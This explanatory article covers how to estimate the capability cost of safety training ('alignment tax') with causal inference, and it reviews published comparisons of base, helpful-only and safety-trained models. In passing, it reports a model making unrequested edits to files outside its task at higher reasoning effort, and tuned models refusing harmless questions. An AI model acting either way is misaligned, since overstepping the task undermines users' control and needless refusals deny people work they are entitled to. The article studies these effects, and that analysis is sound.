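# Estimating the Capability Cost of Safety Training with Causal Inference

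## What is the capability cost of safety training?

The capability cost of safety training is how much less capable a language model becomes because of its safety training. Researchers also call it the alignment tax or the safety tax. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further to be usable assistants, a stage called post-training. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or unauthorised behaviour, such as explaining how to make a weapon or deleting files the model wasn't asked to touch. The capability cost can be zero, or negative if safety training makes the model more capable.

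Comparing a model's test scores before and after safety training isn't enough to measure the capability cost. A released assistant differs from the earlier model in many ways besides safety, and test scores can change for reasons that have little to do with ability. Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened if one thing had been different, offers ways to separate the effect of safety training from these other causes.

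### Where the term came from

The idea of an "alignment tax" is older than the chatbots it now applies to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *aligning adds time* (2017) proposes, without using the word "tax", that a careful project to build an advanced AI aligned with human values would take at least 50% longer than a project cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* lists Paul Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a talk at the EA Global conference, as the first recorded use of the phrase and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and he defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

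Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, applied the term "alignment tax" to language models' test scores and made it familiar. Concerned that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, they ran the same tests with and without an "alignment prompt", a long text placed before each question that showed a polite, helpful and accurate assistant at work. They also fine-tuned models to behave as if the prompt were present. Both interventions were milder than the safety training of current commercial models and don't resemble it. The relevant section is headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", which allows for the possibility that alignment improves performance.

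A few months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), used the term for drops in performance after training on human judgements. The term has since come to cover almost any disadvantage of making AI safe. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike separates lost performance from the expense of alignment work and the delay before release. The capability cost is only the lost performance.

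### Why its size matters

Capability costs matter to developers because customers who care about a particular ability can switch to a rival whose underlying model is equally capable but less aligned. Leike thinks that even a 10% loss of performance from alignment might be prohibitive in such a market. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about safety research, arguing that developers are more likely to adopt a technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to general capabilities. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. The same caution applies to most of the evidence on capability costs.

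The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax summarises two responses that Christiano distinguished. One is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by coordinating a whole group. The other is to reduce it through better methods. Regulators also need to know the size of the tax when they consider requiring safety training. Such a rule burdens firms little if the training barely reduces capability. When the reduction is large, the first firm to adopt the training voluntarily loses business, which strengthens the case for a rule that binds all firms but also makes the rule more expensive for them.

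Safety training gives users worse answers, often without their noticing. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that a response can look fully helpful while leaving out information the model would otherwise have given. They ask whether this affects speakers of different languages equally.

Overestimating the capability cost gives developers a reason to skimp on safety training, and underestimating it leaves users with a less capable tool and nobody looking for the cause. The size of the cost matters much less in some settings. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable in some scenarios for AI systems doing alignment research, which don't have to win customers.

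### From base model to released assistant

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, describes two stages that follow pretraining. The first is "midtraining" on a further selection of data, and the second extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

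Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. This is usually called instruction tuning when the examples teach the model to follow requests in general.

In the next stage, preference training, people or other AI systems compare responses and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, these choices train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

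Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's output is correct. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives mathematics and coding as the common examples. Benchmarks test much the same skills, so this stage can raise scores substantially, whatever effect safety training has.

Safety training has no fixed place in this sequence. Developers can add polite refusals to the supervised examples, add comparisons that favor the safer response to the preference data, and penalize harmful output in the reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from successive stages. The rate of unsafe answers fell at some stages and rose at others, so that pipeline had no single safety step. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) starts earlier,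 adding safety data before instruction tuning, and *Alignment Pretraining* inserts synthetic data into the pretraining mix. A base model built in either way is no longer a starting point free of safety training. Yoon and colleagues limit safety training to post-training. They count safety-focused fine-tuning and preference training but not the filtering of harmful data.

Safeguards outside the model are separate from safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, the general release, has extra safeguards, including classifiers that block certain requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable scores lower than Mythos on a biology test, safety training cannot explain the difference, because both had the same training.

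The same document mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, made during training. Anthropic also gives some outside testers models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both. Strictly defined, a helpful-only model has had the same post-training as the released model except for the safety part. It is the obvious comparison for a released model, but developers seldom publish one.

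### How safety training could affect other skills

A model's skills share the same parameters, so a change made for safety can disturb arithmetic or translation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe one way this happens. Let *g*(safe) be the gradient of the safety objective, the direction in parameter space along which the model's error on safety examples rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters a small distance η the opposite way. Let *g*(task) be the corresponding gradient for some unrelated task. To a first approximation, one safety step changes the error on that task by

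change in task error ≈ −η × ⟨*g*(task), *g*(safe)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. If the gradients conflict, the task error goes up and the model gets worse at the task. If they are at right angles nothing happens to first order, and if they agree the task improves. So the formula allows a loss, no change or a gain, and which one occurs depends on the data and the model.

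The approximation holds only for small steps. Sun and colleagues say that data choice, refusal calibration, training algorithm settings and benchmark sensitivity may also contribute to capability losses. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. The benchmarks Askell and colleagues used range from Lambada, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, to HumanEval, in which it writes short Python functions that a program runs against tests.

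A model's score on multiple-choice questions depends partly on the marking rule. A tester can have the model write out a letter, or can take the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Raw probabilities favour short answers, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one. One correction averages over the length of the answer. For their own alignment tests, Askell and colleagues preferred log[P(*a*|*q*) / P(*a*)], which measures how much more likely answer *a* becomes once the model has seen question *q*.

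Testers also have to prompt a base model differently. It only continues text, so they have to write a document whose natural continuation is the answer. They typically use few-shot prompting, in which the document gives a handful of solved questions in a consistent layout, followed by the new question with its answer left blank. The examples establish a pattern without changing the model's parameters. Askell and colleagues needed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, to get a base model to act as an assistant in open-ended dialogue.

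A tuned model can answer a question presented on its own. The tester puts the question in a chat prompt, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the model replies, often reasoning at some length before answering. A comparison of base and tuned models therefore tends to change the test format as well as the model.

### The simple subtraction and what spoils it

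The naive estimate of the capability cost is

naive cost = score before tuning − score after tuning

Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score on the same tests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which deals with models trained to reason at length, subtracts in the opposite order and attributes any drop entirely to safety alignment. Sun and colleagues' formula uses a pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already post-trained.

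The difference between a model's benchmark scores before and after post-training is an unreliable estimate of the capability cost of safety training. Post-training combines safety training with instruction following and often with practice at mathematics and code, so the difference includes all their effects. Elicitation, meaning the prompts, examples, tools or light fine-tuning used to draw out a model's abilities, may suit one model better than the other. A question format can favour whichever model has seen it more often. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies in the training data, can raise one model's score through memorisation alone. A tuned model may refuse a harmless question that resembles a harmful one, and the benchmark counts the refusal as wrong even if the model could have answered correctly. Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark is a limited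 sample of questions and a model's answers can differ between runs.

Two ideas from causal inference, the counterfactual and the confounder, help to sort this out. For example, a runner buys new shoes in April, and her five-kilometre time is a minute faster in June than it was in March. To measure the shoes' effect, she would need her time in the old shoes on the same day in June, at the same fitness. That unobserved time is the counterfactual, the outcome if she had chosen differently. Her March time is a poor substitute, because she bought the shoes after joining a running club that also had her training three evenings a week. Joining the club is a confounder because it affected both which shoes she wore and how fast she ran.

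The decision to turn a base language model into a product is a confounder, because it leads developers to add safety training along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which change scores on their own. Yoon and colleagues face another confounder when they compare languages. Developers concentrate both pretraining and safety training on English, so a model's poor answer in Thai may reflect weak Thai ability that predates safety training. Yoon and colleagues therefore compare each safety-trained model with an unaligned counterpart in the same language.

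Invented numbers show how far the subtraction can mislead. Suppose a base model scores 62 and the assistant made from it scores 65. The naive cost is −3, an apparent gain. Now suppose a helpful-only version of the assistant would have scored 69:

62 − 65 = (62 − 69) + (69 − 65) = −7 + 4

A base model score of 62 and an assistant score of 65 are consistent with different effects of safety training. If the helpful-only version would have scored 69, the rest of post-training added seven points and safety training took away four. If it would have scored 65, safety training did not change the score, and if it would have scored 60, safety training added five points.

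## Which effect should be estimated, and compared with what?

In that example everything hangs on the helpful-only score, which outsiders rarely see. Statisticians have a notation for this problem. For one model and one benchmark, let Y(1) be the score with safety training and Y(0) the score the same model would have had without it, with the rest of its training unchanged. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. The capability cost is

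capability cost = Y(0) − Y(1)

so a positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. A released model shows only Y(1).

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses heart transplants as its running example. Nobody can observe how a patient who received a transplant would have fared without it. With a language model, a developer can observe both outcomes by copying the weights just before safety training and training the copies differently. The obstacles are expense and secrecy. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that this ideal experiment is out of reach for the largest models and that every practical study approximates it by making some assumption.

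König and colleagues define an effect relative to a training recipe ψ, meaning everything the developer controls, from architecture and data to random seeds. The effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y* is

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

where ∅ stands for leaving the recipe alone, and E for the average over the random variation that remains between runs. With safety training as the change and a test score as the outcome, the capability cost is −τ. The ψ is easy to overlook. The same safety data might cost two points in one developer's pipeline and nothing in another's, and both figures would be correct.

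Individual effects can also cancel out in an average. In the textbook's invented family of 20 people, ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is therefore zero, even though the transplant would kill six people and save six others. Likewise, a model could start refusing some chemistry questions and get better at some history questions, leaving its total score unchanged.

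### The paths from safety training to a score

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In a graph of the capability cost, safety training affects the score along four paths. It can damage the knowledge or skill the model needs to answer. It can make the model refuse a question it could have answered. It can change the answer's format, such as by putting a paragraph of safety analysis where the marking program requires a single letter. And it can make the ability harder to elicit, so that a prompt that used to work no longer does.

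Post-training other than safety training also has its own effect on the score. Comparing the assistant with a helpful-only model excludes that effect from the estimate, because both models have had the same other training.

Nobody knows how much of the effect runs along each path. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some post-training changes refusals and response style more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence in selected models that is compatible with this hypothesis but doesn't establish that post-training affects only style.

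### Four effects worth estimating

Which paths to include depends on who is asking. At least four different quantities go by the name of alignment tax.

The effect of all post-training is the difference between the base model and the finished assistant. It is useful to someone deciding which of the two to build on, and it is the easiest effect to compute because developers of open models often publish both.

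The capability cost, in the strict sense, is the effect of the safety part of training: the difference in capability between a helpful-only model and the assistant. Developers need this estimate to decide whether to adopt a safety method, and regulators need it to decide whether to require one.

Real helpful-only models are imperfect stand-ins for Y(0). Anthropic used one to test Claude Mythos 5.1's knowledge of biological weapons because refusals were lowering the ordinary version's scores. That helpful-only model was an earlier snapshot, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed. Both would probably lower its score and so make safety training appear to reduce capability less than it does. Anthropic also suspected that some faults its reviewers found, such as over-optimistic plans, were more pronounced in the helpful-only model. Either safety training or the later stages of ordinary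 training might have reduced these faults in the ordinary version.

The loss in latent capability is the difference in performance between the same two models after testers have done their best to elicit what each can do. It excludes the effects of refusals and awkward formats as far as possible. It matters to people who assess dangerous capabilities, since anyone who obtains the weights can try the same methods, and to researchers who want to know whether training has erased an ability or only hidden it.

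Customers experience the loss in usefulness as deployed. To measure it, a tester should use requests like theirs at the product's default settings and count unwarranted refusals as failures. Safeguards outside the model also affect customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in a command-line environment, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two have identical weights, so the gap of 5.1 points comes from Fable's stricter safeguards or from chance. (Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice its own standard error if the runs were independent.) To isolate the effect of safety training on customers, a tester would have to use the same safeguards for both models being compared.

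Suppose a base model scores 60 on some benchmark, the helpful-only version 68 and the safety-trained assistant 66. Adding invented scores for the other two comparisons gives four different costs for one assistant:

| Effect | Models compared | Scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All post-training | Base model and assistant | 60 and 66 | −6 |
| Safety part | Helpful-only model and assistant | 68 and 66 | 2 |
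| Latent capability | The same two, after the best available elicitation | 70 and 69 | 1 |
| Usefulness as deployed | The same two, on customers' requests | 64 and 59 | 5 |

In this example, better elicitation recovers half of the 2-point loss. Customers lose more than the benchmark shows because a larger share of their questions are about medicines and computer security. A developer could advertise a gain of 6 while a customer complained of a loss of 5, and both would be telling the truth.

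Even the 2-point effect depends on the training recipe. If the developer had applied the same safety data directly to the base model, its score might have gone from 60 to 57, a loss of 3 points. *Alignment Pretraining* raises a further difficulty because its method puts the safety data into pretraining. Helpful-only post-training on that base model would not produce Y(0). That would require a second pretraining run without the safety data. The paper reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

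### What published definitions assume

Few papers specify which of these effects they mean. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the tax as aligned models being weaker than "raw or unaligned" ones. A raw model is a base model, while an unaligned one could be a helpful-only model. In the invented example, the tax differs by 8 points depending on which of the two is the baseline.

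Jan Leike's definition in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the pretrained model as the baseline. He notes that the tax is then often strongly negative in practical use, since pretrained models aren't trained to be helpful. In OpenAI's human evaluations, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, even when the base model had worked examples in its prompt. A gain that large would hide almost any loss from safety training. Leike also notes that the comparison doesn't account for content restrictions, which may impose their own tax.

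The formula that Sun and colleagues use implicitly sets Y(0) equal to the pretrained score, which is right only if nothing except safety training happened after pretraining. Their experiments come closer to this condition because they start from chat assistants and add 10,000 safety examples. Without the extra training, the models would have stayed as they were, so the starting score is a valid Y(0) for the whole intervention. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the change comes from the safety content and how much from any further fine-tuning. A placebo arm, in which a copy of the model gets the same amount of extra training on unrelated data, would separate the two.

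A different group, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

tax = max(score before − score after, 0)

The cut-off at zero turns every gain into "no tax". This biases the estimate upward, because random error can raise it but never push it below zero. If safety training had no effect and the measured difference had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax would be 2/√(2π), or about 0.8 points. The cut-off also matters in the group's own results, where a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8 to 33.7, while its scores on four other benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. Scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, but applying the cut-off to each benchmark before averaging gives a tax of 1.2 points.

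Blaming the whole drop on safety alignment is also doubtful here, because the method trains on mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems at the same time. When the group left those problems out, the LiveCodeBench score came to 30.1. So the measured tax on coding was 6.0 points with the reasoning data and 9.6 without it. (Leaving the data out probably also disabled the method's protection against conflicting gradients, which needs reasoning examples to work from.)

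Later in the same paper, the group use a much better baseline. For a single training step, they compare the model after the combined safety and reasoning update with the model after the reasoning update alone. This baseline is a true counterfactual because only the safety part of the step is removed. The single-step differences can't simply be added up over a whole run, however, because every step after the first starts from a model that earlier safety updates have already changed. The equivalent baseline for a full run is a second model trained from the start on the reasoning data only.

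*LeakScale* (2026) gives an explicit estimand for how much a model's score rises after training on benchmark material. The study splits its families of questions into two halves and trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each half, using the same number of examples. The effect for a family is the accuracy of the adapter trained on its material minus the accuracy of the other adapter, both measured on that family. The base model's accuracy cancels out of this difference, and the general effects of fine-tuning should largely cancel too. A safety study with the same design would not need to subtract a base model's score.

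### Many versions of safety training

Safety training can be done in different ways, but so far Y(1) has stood for the score "with safety training" as if it were one procedure. In a medical example from *Causal Inference*, a patient might survive a heart transplant by one surgeon but die after one by another, in which case "the effect of a heart transplant" has no single value. The tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that ignoring such differences affects how well a result carries over to new settings, in ways that may be hard to predict.

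Developers can train a model on refusal examples, ranked pairs of answers, or written reasoning about whether a request is acceptable. They can also aim for different behaviour. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse outright with training it to give as much help as is safe. The source of the training text may matter too. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the capability loss to training a model to imitate responses it didn't write, which changes its behaviour across the whole response. It proposes training on the model's own responses instead and concentrating the changes on the words that determine whether an answer is safe.

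Sun and colleagues' gradient-projection study shows how much the version of safety training can matter. They applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), or one after the other, always using the same safety dataset. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. StrongREJECT tests how it responds to harmful requests, and in this study a higher score means a safer model.

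| Training added | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| SFT | 57.1 | 97.3 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 97.7 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 43.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 95.5 |

DPO lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 26 points and Qwen's by only 1. On Llama, SFT lowered the score much less than DPO did, with almost the same StrongREJECT score. On Qwen, DPO lowered instruction following less than SFT did but also improved safety far less, so the difference in capability loss doesn't compare the two methods at equal safety. The effect also depends on the benchmark. Llama's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose slightly under all three treatments.

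*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) suggests either treating each version as a separate treatment with its own effect or averaging over the versions people would actually receive. It defends the average with the example of a health system choosing between surgery and radiation. The system can't have its best surgeon perform every operation, so it needs the average survival rate across the surgeons who would operate. Similarly, a regulator considering a safety training requirement needs the average capability cost over the methods developers would use, because the rule would apply to skilled and clumsy developers alike. A developer choosing a method instead needs the capability cost of that method on its own model.

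### Average and marginal cost

Safety training also comes in doses. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with aspirin, whose "effect" is undefined until someone specifies a dose and an alternative, such as 150 mg a day for five years compared with none. Calling models "safety-trained" or "not safety-trained" puts different doses under one label. VanderWeele and Hernan treat this kind of two-way split as another source of multiple versions of treatment.

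Suppose the first 10,000 safety examples lower a model's capability score by 1 point and the next 10,000 lower it by another 3. The average loss is 2 points per 10,000 examples, but the marginal loss, from the latest 10,000, is 3. A developer deciding whether to add more data needs the marginal loss, while someone deciding whether the model should have had safety training at all needs the total loss of 4 points.

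Most published experiments measure the marginal effect of safety training, because they add safety data to chat models that have already been trained on some. This effect can depend heavily on the earlier training. In Sun and colleagues' results, DPO lowered Qwen's IFEval score by about 1 point when applied alone and 5 points when it followed SFT, but it lowered Llama's score by 26 points alone and 14 after SFT. These figures can't be used to work out how much the original developers' safety training had reduced either model's capabilities.

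Using a small amount of fine-tuning to stand in for a developer's full process, which König and colleagues call a proxy treatment, can also mislead. Their example comes from privacy research, where studies often fine-tune a model repeatedly on some text to estimate how much it would memorise in pretraining. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, so these studies tend to overestimate the leakage. Similarly, adding ten thousand safety examples at the end of training could overestimate or underestimate the effect of safety training that a developer had mixed with everything else. The most direct remedy is to run experiments with matched training runs.

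### Measuring the cost in computing power

Benchmark points are an awkward unit because two points on a school mathematics test and two points on a coding test may be worth very different amounts to a customer, and neither has an obvious price. Leike offers a conversion for one of his three kinds of alignment tax.

His performance taxes are losses in what the model can do, and include all four effects above. Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback that alignment takes. He guessed that developing InstructGPT took between 5% and 20% of what developing GPT-3 took. Time-to-deployment taxes are delays. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three. Developers can sometimes trade one tax for another. For example, Sun and colleagues' gradient method preserves more general ability than plain supervised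 fine-tuning does, but it lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

To convert a performance tax, Leike asks how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the unaligned model's score. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra power is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and a procedure picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as 40%. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post about his essay, pointed out that this should be 30%, because a tenth of the tasks need four times as much computing power and the rest need the same as before, for a total of 1.3 times the original.

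Converting the effect into computing power is useful because computing power has a price. The conversion works with any baseline, so a tester could use a helpful-only model instead of Leike's pretrained one.

But the same loss in points can convert into very different taxes. Suppose the invented assistant, which scores 66 where its helpful-only twin scores 68, has a 66% chance of solving each question on every attempt, and a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. Retrying 3 failed questions for every 100 in the test recovers about 2 points, so the tax is 3%. If the assistant instead always gives the same answer to the same question, because it has lost a fact or reliably refuses, retrying recovers nothing and no finite tax exists.

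Assuming that a program can check the answers is also a large assumption. Coding tasks often come with tests, but nobody has an automatic check for good legal advice. A poor selection procedure would make the tax look bigger than it is.

More computing power can lower a score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium reasoning effort. With more effort, its code met the correctness criteria more often, but the model also made more small, unrequested edits in files outside the task, which count as failures on the benchmark. Its best score on the main version of the test was 50.9%, compared with 53.5% for the earlier Fable 5, and the gap widened at higher effort.

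## What have comparisons of base and tuned models reported?

Much of what people cite about the alignment tax comes from five papers from 2021 to 2023, which studied models far weaker than today's. Some found losses, some found gains in large models, and one found almost no change. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the comparisons can estimate different effects. None of the papers compares a helpful-only model with a safety-trained one on tests of ability, so none measures the capability cost in the strict sense.

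### A prompt in place of training

Askell and colleagues placed an alignment prompt before each question and tested it on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. An advantage of the prompt over training is that a tester can add or remove it without changing the model's parameters. On two coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, it lowered scores slightly at every size.

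For the fine-tuned models, they used a method called context distillation, which minimises

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The distilled models also lost a little on Lambada.

The comparison is nearly ideal for estimating this prompt's effect, but none of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The test format also changed along with the prompt, because prompted models received each problem as a message from a human to an assistant. This matters on Lambada, where formatting changes moved scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capabilities.

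### Losses on public tasks and a partial repair

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by contractors, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The algorithm for the reinforcement learning step was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. OpenAI then ran GPT-3 and the tuned versions on the same public benchmarks with the same prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

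| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

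Plain PPO lowered scores by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The last column shows the results when OpenAI also trained the model to predict its pretraining text during each reinforcement learning update, using eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode. This extra training doubled the training time. It brought SQuADv2 back to GPT-3's level and raised HellaSwag above it, but left translation about 3 points below.

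RLHF normally penalizes a model for drifting too far from its starting point. As a simpler remedy, OpenAI tried raising this penalty on a 1.3-billion-parameter version. Even at 100 times the default strength, the penalty didn't restore scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it reduced the reward substantially.

The size of the remaining loss depends heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, the repaired model scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5, a gap of 12.3 points. With four worked passages in the prompt, the gap shrank to 1.9 points. Because a few examples removed most of the gap, it is unlikely to be entirely due to lost skill.

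These are probably the best-known figures for the alignment tax, but they have little to do with safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) notes that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. OpenAI's own samples support this. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave tips on quiet aisles and switching bar codes, which OpenAI attributed to prioritising helpfulness in the training data.

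Comparing InstructGPT with its base model estimates the effect of all post-training, which in this case included hardly any safety training. InstructGPT therefore works as a rough placebo arm, showing that preference training can lower a benchmark score by many points even when the preferences are about helpfulness.

### Small models lose, large ones gain

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did include harmlessness in training. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the better of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful reply, which the model was then trained to avoid. The team compared models trained on both sets of preferences with the base models they came from, averaging scores over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

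Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models perform worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models outperformed their base models when the prompt contained no examples, and matched them when it included examples. The researchers concluded that the answer to whether RLHF compromises the capabilities of large models is "an almost-categorical no".

The tie suggests that RLHF had mostly taught large models to respond properly to a question asked without examples, since the tuned model's advantage disappeared once the raw model had examples to follow. The coding results fit the same reading. RLHF raised the HumanEval score of a 52-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on Python, even when each version used the best of ten combinations of sampling settings. But prompting the version without RLHF with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

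Bai and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the pattern with model size. They had collected their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models best. They also listed the answer options in multiple-choice questions, which tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. Askell and colleagues did find the same pattern in coding tests with a different intervention, but the pattern still doesn't justify assuming that the cost vanishes in today's much larger models.

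Anthropic already had the models needed for the strict comparison, which is between helpful-only models and helpful-and-harmless ones. Bai and colleagues trained some models on the helpfulness preferences alone and found them far easier to provoke into harmful replies. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes training harmless assistants from purely helpful ones. But the benchmark averages that made the "alignment bonus" well known compare helpful-and-harmless models with base models.

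The closest Bai and colleagues come to isolating the safety part is an experiment on preference models, their term for reward models. They trained these judges on a weighted sum of two errors,

L(total) = L(helpfulness) + λ × L(harmlessness)

and varied the weight λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy at picking the more helpful reply by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter judge and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Since λ was the only thing that changed, this is a genuine effect of putting more weight on safety, and it shrinks with size. It is an effect on a judge, though, and recognising a helpful reply is a different skill from solving an algebra problem.

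### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI published a more even comparison a year later in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gives scores for the GPT-4 base model and the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the American law school admission test, advanced high school papers and three sommelier tests. OpenAI used a few-shot prompt laid out like an answer key, with an explanation before each answer. This removes much of the disadvantage a base model would have if it were given only the question.

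The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI took this to suggest that post-training doesn't substantially alter the base model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Overall, scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Some of the large changes reflect only a few answers, since the microeconomics exam had 30 questions and its fall amounts to four of them. Scores that were already high had little room to rise. In biology, for example, the base model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly.

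OpenAI's average also gives every exam the same weight, although the two mathematics competitions have 25 questions each and the medical knowledge test has 1,080. The score on the medical test dropped from 77.9% to 74.7%, or about 35 answers. Weighting the exams by their number of questions turns the overall gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2. Both figures are close to zero, and the sign of the change depends on the weights.

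OpenAI didn't compare the two models on essays and other free responses, since its way of sampling those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. The result is therefore mainly evidence of what GPT-4 knew and could work out when the prompt made the task clear, and offers little evidence of how useful it was to customers. It also measures the combined effect of all post-training.

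### Capability as the reward rises

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used an instruction-tuned model as the baseline instead of a base model. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then applied RLHF using Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and measured the change over this second step alone, which excludes the gain from instruction tuning. Both models in the comparison were chat models, so the same prompts should suit them about equally.

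The team's main form of RLHF was rejection sampling. The model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. They repeated this for up to ten rounds.

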